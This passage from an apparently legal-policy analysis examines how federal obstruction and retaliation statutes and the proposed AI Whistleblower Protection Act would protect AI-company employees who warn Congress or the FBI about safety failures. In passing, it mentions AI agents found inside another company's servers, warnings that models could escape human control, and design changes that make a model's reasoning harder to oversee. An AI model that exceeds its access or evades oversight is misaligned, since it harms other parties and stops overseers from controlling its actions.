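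New York's labour law may be more useful to a council witness. It protects current and former employees who inform elected bodies, including Congress, about serious dangers to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. But it is a civil statute, and someone who worked in California might not be able to rely on it.

### Dangers that are not crimes

Coxon warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. Developing such a system is not in itself a federal crime. If a researcher gave the same warning to the FBI and lost their job for it, section 1513(e) would probably not apply, because the warning would not concern a possible federal offence.

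The section also requires the information to be truthful, which is hard to establish for a forecast. The engineer can show that a failed test result is genuine, but a claim that the next model has a one in five chance of escaping human control is a judgement, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove it true beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecutor might instead prove that the engineer honestly held that opinion, but an opinion about a lawful danger is still not information about an offence.

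Many complaints that are more concrete have the same weakness. Failing to monitor a model during a test, the subject of the warnings Casar described, is not generally a federal crime. Breaking a state AI law or a voluntary safety promise is not generally one either, although lying to a federal agency about the breach might be.

The Hugging Face break-in is a more difficult example. A person who deliberately used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers would almost certainly commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, and they could not convict OpenAI of that offence without proving that someone there intended the intrusion. But section 1513(e) covers information about "possible" offences. If an employee discovered that the company's agents were inside another firm's servers and told the FBI before anyone knew how they got there,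 a prosecutor could argue that the information concerned a possible crime, because a person might have directed the agents. An employee who reports what a model has already done may therefore be better protected than one who warns about what it might do.

Obstructing a committee's inquiry can be a crime under Section 1505 even when the inquiry concerns lawful activity, which committees often investigate to decide whether to change the law. Section 1512 likewise protects testimony at a hearing about a lawful danger. An engineer worried about such a danger may have more protection when speaking to a committee than to the FBI, at least while the committee is still investigating.

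### AI disclosures that do involve an offence

Suppose the engineer's company told investors that its model had passed every internal safety test, although executives knew it had failed one. If they lied to obtain money, and the test would have mattered to a reasonable investor, they may have committed wire fraud or securities fraud. Both crimes can apply to private as well as public companies. A general claim that the company takes safety seriously would rarely be specific enough to count as fraud.

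A company can also commit an offence by lying to the government, for example by altering a failed test result before sending it to a federal agency, charging the Defense Department for a safeguard it never installed, or giving a congressional committee a false answer during an investigation. Destroying test logs to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime too, as is knowingly exporting restricted AI chips without a licence.

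Most of these crimes involve deceiving someone about a model, not building a dangerous one. An engineer who tells the FBI only that the model failed its test may therefore have little protection under section 1513(e). The engineer would be better protected if they also explained what executives had told investors about the result.

### Five cases

The table applies the statutes to five versions of the engineer's case. It assumes that prosecutors can prove what the company intended, which would often be the hardest part of a prosecution.

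| What the company does | Section 1505 | Section 1512 | Section 1513(b) | Section 1513(e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens dismissal before scheduled testimony | Likely: it threatens a witness during an inquiry | Likely: it uses a threat to prevent testimony | No: it does not threaten injury or damage to tangible property | No: the engineer has not informed a law enforcement officer |
| Dismisses the engineer a week after testimony, with the inquiry open | Arguable: the dismissal may discourage further evidence | Arguable: it may be intended to prevent later testimony | No: losing a job is not bodily injury or damage to tangible property | No: a committee is probably not a law enforcement officer |
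| Dismisses the engineer for giving documents to a senator's aide, with no inquiry open | No: there is no inquiry to obstruct | Arguable: only if the company foresaw a particular hearing | No: there was no violence, damage or official proceeding | No: the aide is probably not a law enforcement officer |
| Cancels equity or starts arbitration after the inquiry ends | No: the inquiry is over | No: unless the company foresaw another hearing | No: shares are not tangible property | No: the engineer informed only Congress |
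| Dismisses the engineer for telling a committee and the FBI about a fraud | Arguable: if the committee is still investigating | Arguable: if the company wanted to prevent further disclosures | No: there was no violence or damage to tangible property | Likely: the FBI received information about a possible federal offence |

In every case the company could say that the engineer had mishandled confidential information. This explanation suits an AI company because evidence about safety may also be a trade secret. In the September letter, Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether design changes to Astra, including one called "opaque recurrence", would make it harder to oversee the model's reasoning. An employee could not explain that problem to a committee in much detail without describing the design. Sayidali and colleagues recall that the AI workers who signed the 2024 open letter complained that broad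 confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

### A threat before the hearing

A week before a committee hearing, a vice-president tells the engineer, "If you testify, you are finished here." The company later says the vice-president was trying to protect trade secrets. That explanation does not fit the words very well, because the threat covered any testimony, and the engineer could describe the failed test without revealing how the model works.

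The company would be in a better position if its lawyer had instead written to ask the engineer not to publish the model's code, and had offered to help arrange for the committee to hear sensitive evidence in private. A jury could then easily believe that the company wanted to protect its secrets while still letting the committee have the evidence.

Suppose the vice-president had said that the engineer could testify but would be fired for mentioning any internal test results. The company's desire to keep those results confidential would not disprove the intent that section 1512 requires, because the company would still be using a threat to make a witness withhold testimony.

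### A dismissal while the inquiry is open

Suppose an engineer at an AI company testifies before a congressional committee, and a week later the company announces that it has fired the engineer for copying safety logs to a personal laptop. The committee has scheduled a second hearing. A prosecutor would have to show that the copying was not the real reason for the firing, and that the company wanted to influence what the committee would hear at the second hearing.

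The company's records could decide the first point. If it had discovered the copying in February, started investigating then, and dismissed two other people for similar conduct, a jury would have good reason to believe its explanation. If it had known about the laptop for months and acted only after the hearing, the explanation would look like an excuse.

A prosecutor would also look for changes in the company's explanation, though these can be misleading when several people are involved. Korbak, Wang and later news reports have described different reasons for the OpenAI dismissals. The differences might mean that the company was looking for excuses, or that the three people dismissed had done different things.

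The company could instead say that it dismissed the engineer for revealing confidential information during the testimony. This defence would be risky, because the company would be admitting that the dismissal was for something the engineer told the committee. It could still argue that it was enforcing a contract and did not care what happened to the inquiry. The prosecutor would reply that the engineer's colleagues had the same information, and that the company must have known they would now be afraid to share it.

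### Documents for a senator's aide

Suppose an engineer at an AI company emails a report of a failed test to a senator's aide when no committee is investigating the company. The company traces the email and fires the engineer two days later, openly citing the email as the reason. A prosecutor could easily prove why the company fired the engineer, but could not prove that it obstructed an inquiry, because there was no inquiry.

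That could change if the aide worked for a committee that had already started asking the company questions. Under section 1512, the prosecutor would instead need evidence that the company was worried about a particular hearing. An email from an executive saying "we have to stop this before the June hearing" might be enough. Without such evidence, the company could say it would have dismissed anyone who sent internal documents to an outsider, which would be hard to disprove.

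The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 might protect the engineer from a trade secret lawsuit. People are not liable under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A senator's aide may well count as a government official. But the act does not stop an employer from dismissing someone, and it is poorly suited to an engineer who reports a danger that isn't illegal.

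### Lost equity after the inquiry

The committee publishes its report and closes the inquiry. Three months later, the company cancels the engineer's shares under a contract clause on confidentiality breaches and starts arbitration for damages. Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams is similar in some ways, although Meta began arbitration before she testified.

The delay makes the company's explanation less convincing, because the company heard the testimony when everyone else did and would have to explain why it waited. But proving revenge would not help the prosecutor much, because none of the three statutes clearly prohibits this kind of retaliation once the inquiry is over. Even excellent evidence of retaliation, such as a message from the chief executive saying "The Senate has finished with this, so take the shares," would not solve that problem.

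The company's motive could become important again if there were a second inquiry. If a House committee had just announced a hearing about the same model, the arbitration claim might be an attempt to keep the engineer away from the hearing. A settlement offer to drop the claim if the engineer returned the documents would support the company's explanation that it was protecting secrets, while an offer to drop it if the engineer declined the committee's invitation would look much more like tampering.

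### Telling a committee and the FBI about a fraud

The engineer gives a committee and an FBI agent the slides that executives used to deceive investors about the failed test. The company learns of both disclosures and fires the engineer for mishandling confidential slides.

If the mishandling was giving the slides to the FBI, the company would come close to confessing by offering this explanation. It might reply that it objected to losing its documents, not to what the engineer told the agent. That distinction is unpersuasive because handing over a document is an ordinary way to provide information, and courts are reluctant to enforce a contract that would conceal a crime.

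The company would have a better defence if the engineer had also copied thousands of unrelated files or sent the slides to a competitor. It could then argue that it would have dismissed the engineer even if the FBI had never been involved.

If the company wanted to prevent further meetings with the agent, prosecutors could also consider section 1512. It prohibits using threats, intimidation or corrupt persuasion to keep someone from telling a law enforcement officer about a possible federal offence. A message warning the engineer's colleagues not to speak to the FBI would be much better evidence of this than the dismissal alone.

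Prosecutors would still need to find out what whoever decided to dismiss the engineer knew. If the company's security team had discovered the email to the FBI but told the engineer's manager only that someone had "leaked documents", prosecutors would have to ask whether anyone on that team had recommended the dismissal because of the email.

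## Would the threat of prosecution deter an AI company?

Since Gary Becker wrote about crime in 1968, economists have analyzed deterrence by comparing what an offender expects to gain with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A one in ten chance of a $10 million fine has an expected cost of $1 million, which would not deter a company from an act worth $5 million. Few companies make this calculation before dismissing someone, and they fear other consequences besides a fine. But the fine is the easiest consequence to measure, and its expected cost is very small for a large AI company.

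### What the fine would cost

Under section 3571 of the U.S. Code (2011), a court can normally fine an organisation up to $500,000 for a felony. The Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term* gives the same figure for every class of felony. A company that harassed a witness would therefore normally face the same maximum fine as one that threatened a witness, although the maximum prison terms for the two crimes differ greatly.

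Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the company took in enough to cover the $500,000 fine about every four minutes. Even a company with a hundredth of that revenue would take in $500,000 in about six and a half hours, though revenue is not profit.

The alternative fine, up to twice the gain or loss, can be much larger. If the engineer lost $2 million in stock, the maximum would be $4 million. If frightening the engineer out of testifying saved the company $100 million by preventing a product delay, the maximum would be $200 million.

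Prosecutors would have trouble obtaining the second figure. They would have to show that the testimony would have caused the delay, and under *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum fine. A court can also refuse to use this figure if calculating the gain or loss would "unduly complicate or prolong the sentencing process".

The table multiplies each of these maximum fines by an assumed chance of conviction.

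| Assumed chance of conviction | $500,000 fine | $4 million fine | $200 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $40,000 | $2 million |
| 10% | $50,000 | $400,000 | $20 million |
| 50% | $250,000 | $2 million | $100 million |

The percentages are assumptions, not estimates. With no known conviction of a company for punishing a congressional informant, even 1% may be too high.

The last column shows a limit of the alternative fine. The company gained $100 million, so the expected fine equals the gain only when the chance of conviction reaches 50%. For any amount gained, if the fine is at most twice the gain, a company that considers only the fine comes out ahead on average when its chance of conviction is below 50%.

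A company's gain from threatening or dismissing an employee depends on when it acts. A threat before the hearing may keep the evidence from the committee. A dismissal afterwards cannot undo the testimony, so it benefits the company mainly by discouraging other employees. Neither the company nor a court could easily estimate what that is worth. A manager who dismisses someone out of anger may not be thinking about gain, in which case a larger fine would have little effect.

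### Costs beyond the fine

In October 2002 a judge fined Arthur Andersen $500,000, the ordinary maximum, for tampering with witnesses in the Enron case. The fine mattered little by then, because the firm had already lost most of its clients and stopped auditing public companies. Little of the firm remained when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Andersen was unusually vulnerable because its business depended on being trusted and it needed regulators' permission to work. Gabriel Markoff, a lawyer, studied publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had gone out of business because of the conviction. An AI company could probably survive a conviction too, but it might have to pay for an internal investigation, hand over years of executives' emails and defend itself at a trial. The legal bills alone could easily exceed $500,000.

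An AI company could also lose government work. Federal agencies can bar a company they consider irresponsible from new contracts, or suspend it while a case is pending. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP in November 2012, shortly after BP agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and lifted the suspension in March 2014. Most of that case concerned deaths and pollution, so an agency might treat a conviction for retaliation more leniently.

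The fear of losing contracts can also discourage a company from helping Congress. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) describes an executive order of 20 November 2026. The order directs agencies to consider debarring contractors or ending their contracts if they fail to notify the White House of requests from Congress or to follow White House instructions on what to withhold. An AI company with defence contracts might see an employee who speaks to a committee without permission as a bigger danger to its business than a prosecution for retaliation. An executive order cannot repeal a criminal statute, but a company could cite this one as evidence of a proper reason for restricting what employees told Congress.

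Public companies must tell investors about important legal proceedings, including ones they know the government is considering. A $500,000 fine alone would rarely be important enough for a company of Anthropic's size to disclose, but a criminal charge against its chief executive would be. Securities rules separately require companies to disclose when a director or senior executive has been convicted of a crime or has a criminal case pending.

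### The executive's calculation

Unlike the company, the person who orders the dismissal risks prison as well as a fine. The maximum fine for an individual is normally $250,000, and the guideline that judges consult for obstruction has long started at 15 to 21 months in prison for a first offender, before any adjustments. Most of the benefit from silencing the engineer would go to shareholders, so a 1% chance of prison might deter an executive even when a 1% chance of a fine would not deter the company.

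The company can usually pay an accused executive's lawyers. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also lets a company reimburse a criminal fine, but only if the executive acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. An executive whose emails showed an intent to retaliate would struggle to meet that condition.

Company lawyers may influence a company's decision more than the odds of prosecution do. A lawyer who hears that a manager wants to dismiss someone a week after they testified to the Senate will notice that section 1505 might apply, and can easily recommend waiting. Professional rules forbid lawyers to help a client commit a crime, and confidentiality does not protect legal advice that a client uses to commit one. The statute can therefore deter a cautious company even if it is unclear whether it applies and prosecutors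 never use it.

The same caution can lead a company to disguise retaliation better. The lawyer might advise the manager to wait until the inquiry closes, collect evidence of poor performance or include the engineer in the next round of layoffs. Each would make a prosecution harder. The engineer would still lose the job, but a little later, which could matter if the committee wanted more evidence.

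### Certainty and severity

Criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. He added that the evidence on certainty is almost entirely about the chance of getting caught, not what happens to offenders afterwards. On this evidence, raising the maximum sentence for retaliation from 10 years to 20 would probably deter little additional retaliation.

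Most of that research is about street crime. A burglar can hope that nobody will learn who did it, but the engineer knows who ended the job. It is uncertain whether anyone with the power to investigate will take an interest, so the nearest equivalent to getting caught may be receiving a subpoena for the personnel department's emails.

*What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, combined the results of earlier studies of corporate crime. It found little clear effect from laws or punishment alone, and a stronger effect from combining several methods, such as regular inspections and penalties. There are no similar inspections for retaliation against people who inform Congress. An investigation usually begins only if the victim complains and someone in authority decides to act.

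Research on whistleblowers suggests that retaliation is common and that money affects whether people speak up. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the employees who had exposed a fraud and whose names were known, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. This figure relies on the employees' own accounts, and those who suffered no retaliation may have been less likely to become known.

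Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that employees reported more workplace safety problems to regulators after their states raised unemployment benefits. Losing a job hurt less, so more people took the risk. The finding supports compensating informants, but it does not show that employers retaliated less. No study appears to have measured whether the threat of prosecution protects people who inform Congress.

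### Who decides, and for how long

A company's estimate of its risk of prosecution also depends on its relationship with the administration. The Comey case showed how readily people suspect political motives in a prosecution under section 1505. The Justice Department could help an AI company by declining a referral without explaining why, or hurt it by pursuing a weak retaliation case that it would have ignored against another company.

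Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, shows how close a company's relationship with the administration can be. Its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, during congressional inquiries into whether its chips had reached China. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson 2026) records that the board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", and that members of both parties demanded to know what that input was. Nobody has accused Nvidia of punishing an informant. But an employee with evidence about the exports might reasonably doubt that the same administration would prosecute the company for retaliation.

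Politically selective enforcement is a poor deterrent. It encourages a company to stay on good terms with the White House, which it can do while treating informants badly. If the informant's evidence also embarrasses the administration, the company and the prosecutors' superiors may both want the informant to stay quiet.

A friendly administration gives a company only limited protection, because section 3282 of the criminal code usually gives prosecutors five years to bring charges. If a company retaliated in December 2026, prosecutors could charge it until December 2031, almost three years after the next president takes office in January 2029. If Meta's first arbitration request, in March 2025, involved a crime, prosecutors could charge it until March 2030. Each later act of retaliation has its own five-year period.

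Prosecution under a later administration is a real risk for a company, though smaller than the time limit for bringing charges suggests. Witnesses forget, managers leave and companies delete old messages. A new attorney general may not want to spend resources on a firing that happened under a previous administration. A president can also pardon the company before leaving office. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned the company that runs BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, which had pleaded guilty to a banking offence.

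### More inquiries from January 2027

Democrats won both Houses in the 2026 midterm elections and will gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Hendrix and Jackson keep a list of the technology investigations that members say they will pursue, with categories for AI companies, data centres and surveillance. Many entries from late November concern Nvidia. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that subpoenas for Nvidia's board already looked likely in early December, and they expect many more hearings from January.

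The new majority cannot change section 1505, but it can make the section apply more often, because a company could be prosecuted for obstructing any inquiry the majority opens. If a committee adopts the questions that Representative Greg Casar and other Democrats sent OpenAI as individual members, a false answer could become a crime, and so could threatening an employee to keep them from helping the committee.

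An inquiry into Nvidia's exports would not protect an engineer at another company who reported a failed safety test. Committees that want to protect AI informants would need to describe their investigations broadly enough to cover the companies and dangers those informants know about.

The change of control could also interrupt informants' protection, because new House committees may take weeks to organise and reopen inquiries that lapsed with the old Congress. The Senate does not start over in the same way, but Chuck Grassley and Josh Hawley will no longer chair the panels investigating Meta, and their successors could let the inquiries lapse. A company that dismissed an informant in mid-January could argue that no inquiry was open. An early vote to continue the inquiries would weaken that argument.

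Democrats will not control the Justice Department before 2029, so their criminal referrals may not lead to charges until then. Committees can still collect evidence. In 2027, for example, a committee could subpoena a company's emails about a recent dismissal, preserving them for prosecutors who take office in 2029 and still have time to bring charges.

### Changing the criminal statutes

Congress could protect its informants from dismissal by adding members, committees and their staff to the recipients of information listed in section 1513(e). An engineer who gave a senator's aide evidence of fraud would then have the same protection as one who gave it to the FBI, even if no inquiry were open. This is the smallest fix, and it would remove the argument over whether a committee investigator is a law enforcement officer.

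A researcher who told a committee about a dangerous but lawful model would still gain no protection. Congress would have to make a second change, perhaps by extending the law to any truthful information about a matter within a committee's responsibility. That would protect AI safety disclosures much better, but it would also make it a felony to punish an employee for almost any conversation with a committee.

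Restoring the property clause that Congress repealed in 1982 would avoid this problem, since the clause protected testimony on any subject. But it would leave out people who wrote unsolicited letters and revive the argument over whether an at-will job is property. Congress could settle that argument by replacing "property" with a list including employment, pay and equity. A clause limited to people who had given evidence to a committee would be easier to defend than one that covered every email to a senator.

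Under either change, the engineer would still depend on a prosecutor. Adding Congress to section 1513(e) would allow some racketeering suits, but only by a victim who could also prove a longer pattern of crime.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A civil claim lets the worker decide whether to start a case. S. 1792, a bill in Congress, would forbid an employer to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for giving information to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". It would also protect testifying in or assisting a congressional investigation. Together, these provisions would cover hearing testimony, staff interviews and unsolicited letters. The bill would apply to current and former employees and independent contractors.

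The information must concern a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who reasonably believed that it did would be protected even if mistaken. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, considers the protection for disclosing dangers the most important part of the bill. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades, and that California's AI law protects safety disclosures only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A warning about a failed test of a released model would probably meet the federal standard, but a general fear that AI might become uncontrollable might not be specific enough.

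The worker would complain to the Labor Department first and could ask for a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If the worker showed that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker to arbitrate first.

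That last rule would keep a company from moving the worker's claim into private arbitration. It would not clearly stop the company from starting its own arbitration over a confidentiality agreement, as Meta did. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, recommends adding a ban on impeding disclosures through such agreements. It also wants courts to be able to order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe an employer retaliated.

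A civil award would not be expensive for a large company either. If the engineer earned $600,000 a year and was out of work for two years, double back pay would be $2.4 million. Assuming a 40% chance that the engineer wins, the expected cost is $960,000, or about seven and a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue. That is still 24 times the expected cost of a $4 million criminal fine at a 1% chance of conviction. The civil claim would be a stronger deterrent, mainly because someone with a strong reason to sue could bring it.

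As of June 2026, the whistleblower bill had not moved since its referral to committee, according to *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker Legisletter. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) wrote in October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, that the House had passed its version of the defence bill but only a committee had passed the Senate's. Neither the whistleblower bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December. If Congress does not pass the whistleblower bill before 3 January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

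Whistleblowers have supporters in both parties, but even groups worried about AI have not made protecting them the first priority. In a September letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations said whistleblower protections deserved attention but left them out of their minimum demands. The groups asked instead for binding safety standards, independent evaluations and respect for state laws.

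Some of the broader AI bills have much higher penalties than the fines for retaliation. The *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order about a dangerous model. The maximum for one day would be 20 times the ordinary maximum fine of $500,000 for threatening an engineer who warned Congress about the model.

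### Protection for contractors and other informants

Some AI workers may already have a civil claim without the new bill. Since 2013, 41 U.S.C. 4712 has protected many employees of federal contractors who tell a member of Congress or a committee's representative about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer at an AI company with federal contracts could try to use this law by complaining to the inspector general of the agency involved. The law does not apply to companies without federal work, and it has exceptions for intelligence agencies.

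Senator Gary Peters has proposed expanding this protection. Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) listed his bill for a House vote on 30 November 2026, but the House postponed the vote after an objection that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Another bill would protect current and former employees who report consumer protection and antitrust violations to the Federal Trade Commission, and would offer them incentives to come forward, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) from Rep. Jan Schakowsky's office. As described, it would not help someone who went only to Congress.

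### Objections to stronger protection

An employee with a grudge could make a false accusation to a committee and then claim protection. Neither Section 1513(e) nor the AI bill protects a deliberate lie, and lying to a committee can be a crime. Section 1513(e) protects only truthful information, a sensible limit for a criminal law that could send a manager to prison. The AI bill's civil protection also covers reasonable mistakes, which is sensible because the company would only have to pay money and restore a job.

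Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A company cannot sue a senator for reading its model's design aloud in the Senate, because the Speech or Debate Clause protects the speech. A committee's promise to keep documents confidential may not reassure a company whose competitors would pay a great deal for them. Supporters can reply that a company should not be able to hide a danger by calling the evidence a secret, and that the AI bill protects only a "lawful act". An employee who broke into a colleague's account to get documents might therefore lose the bill's protection. Congress could reduce the risk further by protecting detailed technical disclosures only when they are made to designated committee staff with secure facilities. That limit would make it harder for employees to approach the senator they trust most, so it should not apply to a simple warning that a model failed a test.

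Employers also object to bringing criminal law into personnel decisions. Managers might keep a poor engineer for fear of an investigation, and an employee who expected to be fired could email a senator so that the firing would look like retaliation. But a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the manager intended to retaliate. Employers have been subject to this rule for people who inform the FBI since 2002, and there is no sign that it has led to many prosecutions of managers.

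Because prosecutors almost never use the criminal law, employers can be reassured that it will rarely punish an innocent manager, but informants should worry that it will rarely deter a guilty one. The civil bill carries a greater risk of unjustified claims, because a worker would need to prove less and could sue without persuading a prosecutor. A company with good records could defeat many of those claims, but it would still have to pay to defend against them.
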